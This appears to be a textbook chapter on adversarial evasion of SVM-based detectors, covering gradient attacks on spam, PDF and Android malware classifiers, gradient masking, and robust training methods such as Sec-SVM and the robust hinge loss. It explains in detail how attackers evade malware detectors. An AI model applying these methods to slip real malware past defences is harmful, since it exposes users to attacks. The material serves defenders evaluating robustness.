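
### Plotting detection rate against budget

Suppose a detector flags all ten attacks in a test set, and their distances from the decision boundary are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.0. An attack evades detection once the attacker's perturbation budget reaches its distance.

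| Budget | Attacks that get through | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 70% |
| 1 | 4 | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 20% |
| 3 | 10 | 0% |

A *security evaluation curve* plots these rates for every budget. Corll measured Mirror's 96.0% recall on unchanged attacks, so it is only the first point of such a curve.

The area under the curve equals the average distance, 1.34 here, but detectors with the same average can perform differently at a given budget. A detector with all ten attacks at distance 1.34 would catch all of them at a budget of 1 and none at a budget of 2, while the detector in the table catches 60% and 20%. The owner should therefore decide which budgets are realistic before comparing detectors.

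Two detectors' curves are comparable only if both detectors have the same false-positive rate, because lowering the threshold raises detection rates without improving the detector. Suppose the detector is linear and a budget of 1 can change its score by at most 1. Lowering the threshold by 0.5 then adds 0.5 to every distance. The detection rate rises from 70% to 100% at a budget of 0.5, from 60% to 70% at a budget of 1, and from 20% to 40% at a budget of 2, but the detector also raises more false alarms.

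In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in 2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli applied the whole procedure to spam filters. They trained linear SVMs and logistic regressions on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. Each feature recorded whether a word was present, and the vocabularies ranged from 1,000 to 20,000 words. The simulated spammer knew every weight and could add or disguise a limited number of words per email. The best attack on a linear filter is easy to calculate because changing a word shifts the score by that word's weight, regardless of the other words.

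Performance was measured as the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate, up to a false-positive rate of 10%. Without an attack, the SVMs and logistic regressions performed almost equally well. Under attack, performance fell to zero once the spammer could change between 30 and 50 words, depending on the filter, which means that the filters caught practically no spam at any acceptable threshold. A test without attacks would not have revealed this weakness or the differences between the filters.

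Curves can also show that a defence works only up to a certain budget. Biggio and Roli describe a humanoid robot that recognises 28 kinds of object by applying SVMs to features from a neural network. One version of the classifier rejects inputs far from the training data. It made a few more mistakes on unaltered images but helped against small changes. It didn't help against larger ones, because of the weakness of reject options described earlier. The altered images produced network features indistinguishable from those of the class the attacker was imitating, although the images themselves still looked nothing like it.

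### Searching for the lowest score

For a kernel SVM, the owner has to search for the attacker's best change. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a study first published in 2013, write the problem as

$$\min_{x'}\ f(x') - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{benign}} \exp\left(-\frac{d(x', x_i)}{h}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x', x) \le \text{budget}.$$

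Here $x$ is the original attack, $x'$ is the changed version and $d$ is a distance. The first term is the detector's score. The sum is large where the $n$ known benign examples are dense, so subtracting it favours changes that make the attack resemble them. The constant $h$ sets how far each benign example's influence reaches, and $\lambda$ sets how much resemblance counts, with only the score counting when $\lambda = 0$.

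They solve this by *gradient descent*. The search repeatedly calculates the slope at the current point and takes a small step downhill. If a step exceeds the budget, the search moves back to the edge of the allowed region. For a linear SVM, the slope of the score is the same everywhere:

$$\nabla f(x) = w.$$

For a Gaussian kernel, it is

$$\nabla f(x) = -2\gamma \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}(x - x_i).$$

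Each support vector contributes a slope along the line that joins it to the input, and this slope soon becomes negligible as the distance grows. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, one support vector contributes a slope of 0.74 at distance 1, 0.0007 at distance 3 and about $10^{-10}$ at distance 5. Far from all the data, the total slope is practically zero and can't guide the search.

A detector with a single feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose it has an attack at 0 and a benign example at 4 as its support vectors, and the score

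$$f(x) = e^{-x^2} - e^{-(x-4)^2} + 0.1.$$

The detector passes only inputs between about 2.5 and 5.5. Two new attacks, at −0.5 and 0.5, both score 0.88, and the budget is 3.5. From 0.5, the score falls to the right, so the search moves towards the benign example and evades the detector. From −0.5, the score falls to the left, so the search moves left, where the score levels off at 0.1 and the detector still flags the result. An input that passes is only 3.0 to the right, within the budget. With $\lambda = 20$ and $h = 2$, the benign-density term outweighs the slope of the score at −0.5, so the search moves right and reaches an input that passes.

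If the offset is −0.1 instead of 0.1, the attack at −0.5 can evade the detector by moving about 1 to the left, where it resembles nothing in the training data. Biggio and colleagues therefore recommend that a detector enclose the benign examples tightly and flag everything else, though they expect this to cause more false alarms. Attackers would then have to imitate benign inputs, which may be impossible for a file that must still contain working malware.

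Biggio and colleagues used handwritten digits to show the effect of the density term. They trained a linear SVM on 100 images to tell threes from sevens, then changed a three until the SVM classified it as a seven. They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels, an average of about six per pixel on a scale of 255. Without the density term, the score fell quickly and the final image only faintly resembled a seven. With it, the score fell more slowly and the image looked like a mixture of the two digits. So a linear SVM can confidently classify an image as a seven even when it barely looks like one.

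### PDF malware with full and limited knowledge

In the main experiment of their 2013 study, Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files, split into training and test sets in five different ways. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. The simulated attacker had a budget of up to 50 added keywords and could not remove any, because removing parts of a file tends to break it. The threshold gave a false-positive rate of 0.5% throughout.

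With full knowledge and no density term, the attacker evaded the linear SVM almost every time after adding only five to ten keywords. Changing $C$ made no difference. Evading the SVM with a Gaussian kernel took somewhat more keywords.

With limited knowledge, the attacker trained a surrogate on just 100 files and optimised the changes against it. The success rate was only slightly lower, so keeping the weights and training data secret protected the detector very little. But the attacker still knew the features and the type of classifier, and the detector labelled the 100 files, which came from the same collection as its own data. An attacker who had to guess the features would probably do worse.

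The density term made attacks on the linear SVM less successful because they took a less direct path to the boundary. Against the Gaussian SVM with $\gamma = 1$, it clearly helped attackers with full knowledge, because the search without it had stalled at points that the detector still flagged. It brought no significant improvement for attackers with limited knowledge, according to the 2014 chapter by Biggio and colleagues.

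Biggio and colleagues also attacked neural networks. The networks' scores were almost flat far from the boundary, so the search without the density term couldn't start for many files, which made the networks seem much more robust than the SVMs. With the density term, the attack evaded the networks far more often.

### When a weak attack makes a detector look strong

In the one-feature example, the plain search gives a detection rate of 50% at a budget of 3.5, but the true rate is 0%. The gap is due to *gradient masking*, in which an attack that relies on the slope of the score fails because the slope doesn't point toward a successful change, even though one exists within the budget.

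Biggio and Roli describe how a weak attack misled researchers about the robustness of SVMs. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tried to evade a Gaussian-kernel SVM that detected PDF malware, and their most aggressive attack succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected that the kernel's complex transformation made it hard to tell which features to change. But their attack was suited to linear classifiers, so it was a poor test of a nonlinear one. The classifier's gradient shows which features to change. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too.

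An owner can check for masking by raising the budget until it allows any change at all. The attacker could then turn every attack into a copy of a benign input, so the detection rate has to fall to zero. If it levels off at 40%, the search is failing. (When the attacker can only add things, the rate may level off for a legitimate reason.)

Benign examples can be used to check the detector without a search. If the detector passes a benign example that lies within an attack's budget, then changing the attack into that example evades the detector, at least in feature space. In the one-feature case, the benign example at 4 is 4.5 away from the attack at −0.5, so the smallest change that evades the detector is at most 4.5, even if the gradient search returns a larger value.

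Another sign of masking is that an attack designed for the detector does worse than one that ignores it, as happened in one of the SafetyNet tests. Success with changes found on a smoother surrogate is also suspicious when a direct gradient attack fails. Biggio and Roli mention that distillation, a neural-network defence, failed against such surrogates. With a Gaussian SVM, the risk of masking depends on $\gamma$, which sets the kernel's width. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (2017) defines this width as $\sqrt{2/\gamma}$, so increasing $\gamma$ from 1 to 5 narrows the kernel from 1.41 to 0.63 and leaves the SVM's output flat over more of the input space.

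### A PDF detector that seemed to recover

In *Malware Detection in PDF Files using Machine Learning* (2018), Cuan, Damien and colleagues built a detector, evaded it and then repaired it. They trained a Gaussian-kernel SVM on counts of 21 kinds of object in PDF files, using a collection of 10,000 clean and 10,000 malicious files. They claim in their abstract that it detected 99.7% of malware, but this is probably its accuracy on all files, which they report as 99.70% in one of their tables. In the one test for which they break down the errors, it missed 29 of 2,622 malicious files, a recall of 98.9%, and flagged three of 5,465 clean ones.

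Cuan and colleagues then attacked the detector by gradient descent, with full knowledge of it and no limit on additions. The attack succeeded every time when measured on feature values alone. Real counts have to be whole numbers, so they rounded the values and rebuilt the files, and 97.5% still evaded detection.

The simplest repair was to cap the counts. With a cap of 1, each feature only records whether a kind of object is present, so adding more of the same has no effect. This stopped 99.6% of the attacks and left accuracy at 99.48%. But the procedure for choosing the cap applies it to feature values that the attack had already forged, so the 99.6% measures protection against attacks made for the old detector. An attacker who knew about the cap would instead look for useful kinds of object that the file doesn't yet contain.

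Feature selection had a better test. Cuan and colleagues ran the attack, removed every feature it had used, retrained the SVM and attacked it again, until no features the attack could use remained. This blocked every attack, but often left too few features to detect malware reliably. It reduced the original 21 features to six, with an accuracy of 98.03%. Some versions with further pruning kept only one to three features and had an accuracy of about 56%, hardly better than guessing. Combining the cap with feature selection gave the best compromise, stopping 99.99% of attacks with nine features and an accuracy of 99.22%.

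If every feature left after selection has a positive weight in a linear SVM, no addition can lower the score. A Gaussian SVM offers no such guarantee, because its score can rise at first and then fall as a count increases. A gradient search may stop before the count is high enough for the score to fall.

The third repair was to add ten forged files to the training set as malicious examples, retrain the SVM and repeat the attack.

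| Retraining rounds completed | Attack success | Attack steps | Accuracy | Support vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 800 | 99.70% | 293 |
| 1 | 90% | 1,800 | 99.68% | 308 |
| 2 | 0% | 3,000 | 99.67% | 312 |

Cuan and colleagues tested the recovery against renewed attacks, but used the same gradient descent each time. They conclude that retraining completely prevents the attack. The growing number of steps fits that conclusion, since the attack may have had to move the files further. It would also fit gradient masking, if the score had become flatter around the forged files. They leave other kinds of attack to future work, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

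Checking against benign examples could help to settle the question. Suppose a malicious file has counts of (1, 0, 2) and a clean one has (1, 3, 2). Three additions make the counts identical, so the SVM must either miss the malware or flag the clean file. Since Cuan and colleagues put no limit on additions, a true detection rate of 100% with almost no false alarms is possible only if hardly any malicious files can be matched with clean ones in this way. They don't report this comparison, which would have required no new attack.

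### Flagging disagreement among many SVMs

A detector can report uncertainty instead of trying to classify every attack correctly, but a single SVM does this poorly. In *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis*, Smutz and Stavrou (2015) reproduced a gradient attack with a density term on PDF malware. The SVM misclassified the altered files with high confidence, giving them an average probability of only 8.9% of being malicious.

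They replaced it with an *ensemble*, a group of 100 SVMs that each use a random subset of the features and vote on every file. If a share $v$ of them votes "malicious", the agreement is

$$A = 2\,\lvert v - 0.5 \rvert.$$

A vote of 80 to 20 gives an agreement of 0.6. The ensemble labels a file "uncertain" when agreement is below 0.5, which happens when between 25% and 75% of the SVMs vote "malicious". The idea is that an attack that imitates benign files on some features will cause errors only in the SVMs that rely on those features.

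| 100 files of each kind | Benign | Uncertain | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered benign files | 93 | 7 | 0 |
| Unaltered malicious files | 0 | 2 | 98 |
| Attack knowing the features | 3 | 97 | 0 |
| Attack knowing features and training data | 8 | 92 | 0 |

Only three and eight of the altered files passed as benign. The "uncertain" label kept these numbers low, because with an ordinary majority vote, 199 of the 200 would have passed.

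Smutz and Stavrou report that only 4.5% of the unaltered files were uncertain, but half of the unaltered files were malicious. Among the benign files, 7% were uncertain. In mostly benign traffic, the detector's owner would therefore have to send about seven in every hundred files to a second check, which is a lot if attacks are rare.

The result also depended heavily on the size of the feature subsets. In the tuning runs, when each SVM had 10% of the features, they caught 99 and 92 of the 100 altered files, counting "uncertain" as caught. With 12.5% of the features, they caught five and one. With 5%, they caught nearly all the attacks but recognised only two of the 100 benign files as benign. Smutz and Stavrou chose the best setting using the same attacks they report results for, so a new attack might well need a different one. Giving each SVM a different subset of the training files, rather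 than of the features, didn't help at all.

The attacks in the table targeted a single SVM, not the ensemble. A gradient attack on the ensemble seems more feasible than Smutz and Stavrou claim. They rule it out because the ensemble no longer has one predictable boundary, but an attacker who knows or can imitate the 100 SVMs could lower their average score. Although the votes change in jumps, the scores behind them change continuously, and the gradient of the average score is the average of the 100 gradients.

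Another test in the same study suggests how much attackers can gain from knowing more about a detector. PDFrate, an existing detector, is an ensemble of 1,000 decision trees. With the same rule for uncertain files, it passed two of 100 altered files as benign when the attacker knew only its features. It passed 33 when the attacker also knew its training data and type of classifier and could test changes on an accurate copy. Anyone using an SVM ensemble would need to run the equivalent test before relying on disagreement among its classifiers as a warning.

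### Changes that no real input could show

All these attacks start by changing feature values. If no real file or message could have the resulting features, the test exaggerates the danger. For example, a search over Mirror's character runs might switch on "ignor" and leave "ign" off, but no text contains the longer run without the shorter one.

The simplest remedy is to build the known rules into the search, as Biggio and colleagues did when they allowed only additions to PDF files. Some rules are hard to write down. Features such as character runs also can't easily be turned back into a real input. For these, Biggio and colleagues suggest changing the real object at each step of the search and choosing the feasible version whose features are closest to the desired ones. The owner can do this with harmless test objects, since the aim is to find out which feature combinations are possible.

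An attack that works in theory may lose little or much of its success in practice. For Cuan and colleagues' detector, rebuilding the files reduced the attack's success only from 100% to 97.5%, although they don't report checking that the malware still worked. The attacks on PDFrate lost more. Smutz and Stavrou explain that many of PDFrate's features depend on one another, so changing one also changes others. The altered files generally ended up between the original malicious file and the benign file the attack was trying to match. Features that look redundant in an ordinary test can therefore make evasion harder.

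A test on features can also be too optimistic, because it covers only the changes its designer thought of. One set of attacks on PDFrate nested a malicious document inside a harmless one, where the feature extractor didn't process it. A newer version of PDFrate classified 81 of 100 such files as benign. Tests that change the feature values within a set limit would have missed this weakness, whatever the limit, because the features hardly reflected the malicious part. When Smutz and Stavrou extracted the nested document and ran PDFrate on it separately, PDFrate scored it as 100% malicious.

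The detector's owner can plot one curve of the detection rate for changes to the features and another for changes to real objects. The first curve gives a minimum rate if the search on features is thorough and its budget covers everything an attacker could do. The second gives a maximum, because a better attacker might find feasible changes that the test missed.

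## Training a linear SVM to withstand perturbation

Cuan and colleagues repaired their PDF detector by adding forged files to the training data, which protects it only against the kinds of change their search had found. A linear SVM can be trained without such a search, because a formula gives the worst allowed change to each training example. Adversarial training on these changes adds only one term to the hinge loss.

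### The robust hinge loss

Suppose an attacker can change an example $x$ with label $y$ by any $\delta$ up to a budget $e$. The worst loss the attacker can cause is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le e}\ \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y\,(w \cdot (x + \delta) + b)\bigr).$$

The change adds $w \cdot \delta$ to the score, so the second term in the brackets becomes $1 - y f(x) - y\,w \cdot \delta$. The hinge loss never falls when this term rises, so the attacker only has to make $-y\,w \cdot \delta$ as large as possible. For every allowed change, the opposite change is allowed too, so the label makes no difference to how large it can get. The maximum is $e$ times the dual norm of the weights, the quantity that also sets an input's distance from the boundary. The result is the *robust hinge loss*:

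$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y f(x) + e\,\lVert w \rVert_q\bigr).$$

*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) derives the same formula for the last layer of a neural network, where the changes affect the network's internal representation of an input.

The training problem stays convex because, for each example, $1 - y f(x)$ is linear in $w$ and $b$, every norm is convex, and replacing negative values of a convex function with zero leaves it convex. *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines* (2026) adds that the usual $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ makes the problem strongly convex, so only one set of weights is best. Its version gives each example its own perturbation budget, which can be pictured as a ball around the example that training aims to keep entirely on the correct side.

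Separate budgets let the owner decide who can change their inputs. The table shows what happens to the seven-message filter with $C = 1$ and a budget of 1 in the sum norm, which lets a sender add or remove one counted item.

| Training messages | Who has a budget | Each weight | Offset | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Nobody | 0.5 | −1.5 | $x_1 + x_2 = 3$ |
| 1 to 6 | Everybody | 1 | −3 | $x_1 + x_2 = 3$ |
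| 1 to 6 | Attackers | 0.67 | −1.67 | $x_1 + x_2 = 2.5$ |
| 1 to 7 | Everybody | 0.4 | −1.8 | $x_1 + x_2 = 4.5$ |

Giving both classes the same budget leaves this boundary where it was, because it was already halfway between the two classes. Giving only the attackers a budget moves the boundary towards the benign messages, so the senders of attacks 4 and 5 have to remove three items instead of two.

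In the last row, which includes the newsletter, robust training makes the filter worse. Attacks 4 and 5 score only 0.2, and removing one item from either gets it past the filter. Any line that classifies the newsletter correctly misses attacks, and the extra term raises the newsletter's loss further as the weights grow. The lowest total loss comes from small weights and a boundary close to the two weakest attacks. An owner should measure robust accuracy after training rather than assume it has improved, and look closely at benign examples that the SVM can't classify correctly.

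### The attacker's norm decides which weights to penalise

| Attacker's norm | Typical change | Added penalty | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | A little to every feature | Sum of the absolute weights | Many become zero |
| Euclidean | Limited total length | Euclidean length of the weights | All shrink |
| Sum | A lot to a few features | Largest absolute weight | They become more equal |

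*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) compares the first two cases to standard statistical methods. Training against the maximum norm resembles Lasso, which uses only some of the features. Training against the Euclidean norm resembles ridge regression, which keeps them all but gives them smaller weights.

Training against perturbations bounded in the maximum norm concentrates the weights on fewer features, while training against the sum norm spreads them over more. Using fewer features helps against small changes to every pixel, as the 784-weight example showed, but it leaves the detector vulnerable to an attacker who changes a handful of words. Training with the wrong norm may make the detector easier to evade than ordinary training would.

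### What ordinary regularisation already provides

An ordinary SVM already has a penalty on large weights, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$. Penalties of this kind are called *regularisation*, and the usual reason for them is to stop the SVM from fitting accidents in the training data. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that such a penalty is also a form of robust training. If no hyperplane classifies all $m$ training examples correctly, then minimising

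$$\max_{\lVert\delta_1\rVert_p + \dots + \lVert\delta_m\rVert_p \le c}\ \sum_{i=1}^m \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y_i f(x_i + \delta_i)\bigr)$$

is the same problem as minimising

$$c\,\lVert w \rVert_q + \sum_{i=1}^m \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y_i f(x_i)\bigr).$$

The budget $c$ is shared by the whole training set, so an attacker who uses it all on one example has none left for the others.

The proof uses the fact that, whatever the weights, at least one example is on the wrong side, and its hinge loss rises by one for every unit that its margin falls. Applying the whole perturbation budget to that example therefore adds exactly $c\lVert w \rVert_q$ to the loss. No other allocation can add more, because the hinge loss never rises faster than this.

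The standard SVM squares the norm, but Xu and colleagues note that this only changes the constant in front of the penalty. At the solution, the matching budget is $c = \lVert w \rVert / C$. For the seven messages, it is 0.71 with $C = 1$ and 4.04 with $C = 0.1$. The filter with $C = 0.1$ is trained for a much larger disturbance, yet it is easier to evade. This can happen because the theorem concerns the total loss on the training set, which can be low even when particular attacks are right next to the boundary.

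Because the budget is shared, an owner also can't reach every level of robustness by increasing the regularisation. To cover a budget of $e$ for every example, $c$ would have to be $m$ times $e$. Xu and colleagues regard a penalty that grows with the number of examples as far too conservative. On the seven messages, all the weights become zero once $c$ reaches 7.07, about one unit per message, and the filter then lets every message through. The robust hinge loss with a Euclidean budget of 1 for each message still gives weights of 0.48, because the extra term adds nothing to the loss for examples far enough from the boundary.

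The theorem's condition often fails for text, because a detector with more features than training examples can usually separate the examples perfectly. Mirror has up to 15,000 features for 5,000 samples. When the condition fails, the penalty gives an upper limit on the worst total loss rather than its exact value.

Researchers have since obtained similar results with other kinds of shared budget. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) limits the average distance the data can move, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, and forbids changes to the labels. With the hinge loss, the resulting problem again pairs the attacker's norm with its dual.

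### Why even weights make evasion harder

Suppose a detector has five features, each present or absent, and an offset of −4.5. Two sets of weights both give a score of 3.5 to an attack in which all five features are present.

| Weights | Score at first | One feature removed | Two removed | Three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| 1.6 each | 3.5 | 1.9 | 0.3 | −1.3 |

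The attacker removes the features with the largest weights first. It takes one removal to evade the detector with uneven weights and three to evade the detector with even weights.

Making the weights even changes other decisions too. An input with the first feature and one other scores 0.5 on the uneven detector and −1.3 on the even one, so the even detector misses attacks that show one strong sign and little else. An input with three of the weaker features scores −1.5 on the uneven detector and 0.3 on the even one, so the even detector flags it, which is a false alarm if the input is benign. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often such inputs occur.

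Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, applied the idea to Drebin, a linear SVM that detects malicious Android apps. Drebin's features record whether an app contains certain strings, such as a request for permission to send text messages. Changing $k$ features of this kind can lower the score by at most $k$ times the largest absolute weight, so a cap on the weights limits what each change can achieve. Their version, Sec-SVM, keeps the ordinary SVM objective and adds the condition

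$$w_j^{\text{lower}} \le w_j \le w_j^{\text{upper}} \quad \text{for every feature } j.$$

The effect is similar to adding the penalty for the sum norm, but the owner can set different limits for different features. The lower limit matters because an attacker can also add features with negative weights, which make an app look benign.

The data consisted of 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. Demontis and colleagues reduced more than a million features to 10,000, trained on 30,000 apps at a time and averaged ten runs. They chose the limits by simulating attacks on validation data and maximising

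$$\text{detection rate without attack} + 0.01 \times \text{average detection rate under attack},$$

with all detection rates measured at a false-positive rate of 1%. The small factor kept them from giving up much ordinary accuracy for security.

An attacker with full knowledge had to change two features to reduce the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60%, and 15 to do the same to Sec-SVM. Demontis and colleagues call this about a tenfold improvement, though the ratio is 7.5. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, which explains most of the difference. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the ordinary SVM.

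They also tested an older way of evening out the weights, which averages 50 linear SVMs, each trained on a random 80% of the apps and half of the features. This gave the best detection rate without an attack, above 96%. But its largest weight was about 1, and it was easier to evade than Sec-SVM.

The simulated attacker could add entries to an app's *manifest*, the file that lists its components and permissions, but couldn't remove any. Demontis and colleagues therefore tried using manifest features alone. The resulting detector did significantly worse on unaltered apps, which suggests that features that are hard to remove are useful only if they also separate the classes.

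After enough changes, the malware had almost the same features as benign apps, so no choice of weights would let Sec-SVM separate them, and no other detector using those features could either. Demontis and colleagues argue that so many changes may break the malware or leave traces. They made the 15 changes to feature values and didn't build the altered apps.

Capping weights also gives less protection when features overlap, because one edit can change many of them at once. Replacing one character can change up to 24 of Mirror's character runs, so even if no weight exceeds 0.1 in size, a single replacement can lower the score by up to 2.4. The detector's owner therefore needs to limit the combined effect of one edit as well as the weight of each run.

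### Training for deleted features

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, describe the attacker more concretely, as somebody who can set any $K$ features of an example to zero. The worst deletions are those of the features that contribute most to the margin. If $s$ is the sum of the $K$ largest values of $y w_j x_j$, the loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y f(x) + s\bigr).$$

With $K = 1$, $s$ is 4 for the uneven detector above and 1.6 for the even one. Unlike a penalty on the norm, $s$ depends on the example. The attacker can't delete a feature that an example doesn't contain, so a large weight on that feature adds nothing to the example's loss.

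Globerson and Roweis turn this into a large quadratic program, a standard type of convex problem. They considered it practical up to roughly 1,000 examples and 1,000 features. At that size it has on the order of a million variables, compared with about 2,000 for an ordinary SVM.

The researchers tested the robust SVM on pairs of handwritten digits that an ordinary SVM often confused, such as 4 and 9. They trained both SVMs on 50 images of each digit and deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels in each test image. As they deleted more pixels, the robust SVM's error rate rose more slowly than the ordinary SVM's. On a collection of 4,601 emails described by 57 features, the robust SVM did better even with nothing deleted, perhaps because the ordinary SVM overfitted the 50 training emails. On a second collection, drawn from one researcher's personal email, it kept its advantage until about 20 of the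 185 terms were deleted. Beyond that, both SVMs did no better than always guessing the more common class.

The digit tests deleted pixels at random, which is much milder than the attack the method prepares for. For the digits 4 and 7, training with $K = 25$ worked best when 50 pixels were missing. The results show that the method can handle missing information, but they don't measure how many deletions an informed attacker would need. The method also doesn't account for additions, such as a spammer padding a message with harmless words, whereas Sec-SVM's lower limit covers that case.

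### Attackers who move towards benign data

Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012), in *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, assume that only malicious inputs change and compare two kinds of attacker. A *free-range* attacker can move every feature towards its smallest or largest possible value, by up to a share $C_f$ of the distance. A *restrained* attacker can only move it towards a typical benign value $t$. For a feature with value $x$, the largest move is

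$$C_\xi \left(1 - C_\delta \frac{|t - x|}{|x| + |t|}\right) |t - x|.$$

With $x = 1$, $t = 3$, $C_\xi = 1$ and $C_\delta = 0.5$, the share in brackets is 0.75, so the attacker can raise the feature by up to 1.5, from 1 to 2.5. The share shrinks as $x$ and $t$ get further apart relative to their size. Zhou and colleagues give the example of someone using a stolen credit card, who can imitate an ordinary purchase by spending less but makes less profit.

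For the tests, they moved every malicious example part of the way towards a randomly chosen benign one. The table shows accuracy for some settings on spam emails and spam web pages. At 100%, each malicious example is a copy of a benign one.

| Data and detector | No attack | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, ordinary SVM | 88.4% | 81.2% | 76.1% | 68.6% | 59.1% |
| Email, free-range, $C_f = 0.5$ | 87.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% | 80.4% | 59.1% |
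| Email, restrained, $C_\delta = 0.5$ | 87.4% | 86.0% | 84.9% | 80.4% | 58.6% |
| Web, ordinary SVM | 87.1% | 76.9% | 65.9% | 51.2% | 42.8% |
| Web, free-range, $C_f = 0.5$ | 68.4% | 64.9% | 61.7% | 65.8% | 57.2% |
| Web, free-range, $C_f = 0.9$ | 60.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| Web, restrained, $C_\xi = 0.5$ | 85.5% | 83.3% | 77.2% | 64.1% | 45.4% |

On the emails, both versions lose about one percentage point of accuracy without an attack and gain about 12 points under a 70% attack. The web pages are harder to separate, and the free-range version with $C_f = 0.5$ loses almost 19 points on them even without an attack. With $C_f = 0.9$, its accuracy doesn't change under attack, probably because it flags every page, which would make it useless as a detector.

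When there is no attack, the restrained version does as well as the ordinary SVM on the web pages only at the mildest setting Zhou and colleagues tried, although they write that it loses nothing. It loses 1.6 points with $C_\xi = 0.5$ and about five with $C_\xi = 0.9$. The benefits can also be very small. On artificial data with overlapping classes, the restrained version reached at most 72.1% under the 50% attack, compared with 71.4% for the ordinary SVM.

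The attack in these tests did not use the detector's weights. Zhou and colleagues made it different from the attacks assumed in training so that the comparison wouldn't favour their method, but an attacker who knew the weights could probably do more damage with smaller changes. The results are also accuracies at whatever threshold training produced, so unlike the Drebin results, they don't show how much malicious material each detector would catch at the same false-positive rate.

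### Faster solvers and slow convergence

In 2022, *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* described this kind of training as convex but quite inefficient, and called for specialized solvers. Two years later, Ribeiro and colleagues provided such solvers.

The dual norm has corners, for example where a weight passes through zero, and these slow the convergence of gradient methods. Ribeiro and colleagues replace $e\lVert w \rVert_q$ in the loss with a new variable $t$, constrained to be at least as large as the term it replaces (they also rescale $t$, for speed). The loss is then smooth, and the corners appear only in the constraint. After every gradient step, a correction that takes little compute moves the weights and $t$ to the nearest values that satisfy the constraint.

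To reduce the guaranteed error by a factor of 100, the older approach needs 10,000 times as many steps, the basic new solver needs 100 times as many, and an accelerated version needs 10 times as many. The new solvers require a smooth loss, so they work with the squared hinge loss, which LinearSVC uses by default, but not with the ordinary hinge loss.

FGSM and PGD are standard methods for finding attacks on neural networks. On a linear model, PGD's extra steps bring no benefit when the perturbation is measured in the maximum norm, because FGSM already finds the worst perturbation exactly.

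The new solver's most striking speed result was in regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. On genetic data from 504 lines of wheat, it finished in under five minutes, while a general-purpose solver hadn't finished after a day. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested their regression models under attack. With a budget of 0.2 in the maximum norm, adversarial training predicted better than Lasso on all seven datasets, by margins ranging from slight to very large. They report no equivalent test for classifiers.

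They also offer a default budget for regression, the smallest that would nearly always make all the weights zero if the values to predict were pure noise. This avoids tuning the budget by cross-validation, but the default is calculated from the training inputs, not from what an attacker can do, so a detector's owner still has to choose the budget from a description of the attacker.

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) shows how slowly plain gradient descent can approach the most robust direction. Its example has two training examples with the same label, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and a budget of 0.25 in the maximum norm. The attacker can reduce the second feature of the first example to zero, and the most robust weights ignore that feature altogether. After $t$ steps, the direction of the weights is still wrong by about

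$$\frac{\ln \ln t}{\ln t},$$

whatever the step size. That is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion, although the formula is exact only in the limit. An owner who trains by gradient descent and stops when the loss looks low may therefore have a noticeably less robust detector than the theory promises. Solving the problem with an explicit penalty on the weights avoids this.

### When the assumed attack is the wrong one

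Every method in this section prepares the detector for an attack that its owner has chosen in advance. Real attackers may do something else, and the five-feature detector shows how serious this can be. The weights (8, 0, 0, 0, 0) give the attack the same score, 3.5, as the other two sets of weights. The absolute weights add up to 8 in all three sets, so the robust hinge loss for the maximum norm is also the same. Training against small changes to every feature therefore does not favor the other two sets over this one, which fails when the first feature disappears.

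Even weights can be wrong too. Suppose the first feature costs the attacker 4 to remove, perhaps because the attack hardly works without it, while the others cost 1 each. Evading the detector with weights (4, 1, 1, 1, 1) then costs 4, whether the attacker removes the first feature or all the others. Evading the even detector costs only 3. For a weighted sum norm like Lowd and Meek's, in which feature $j$ costs $c_j$ per unit of change, the dual norm is

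$$\max_j \frac{|w_j|}{c_j}.$$

The penalty therefore allows larger weights on features that are hard for an attacker to change. Demontis and colleagues suggest doing this where the owner can judge how hard each feature is to change, but point out that ranking features this way is difficult in practice and that treating them all alike may be safer. If the owner wrongly believes that a feature is hard to change, an attacker can exploit the large weight on it.

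Xu and colleagues propose estimating the disturbance from data. The owner splits the training set in half, treats one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and measures how far the examples differ and in which directions. This captures natural variation, which may look quite different from evasion. For a detector, a better source would be real attacks, each paired with the version its sender tried after being blocked. If the senders had usually changed three words, for example, the sum norm and a budget of about 3 would be a reasonable start.

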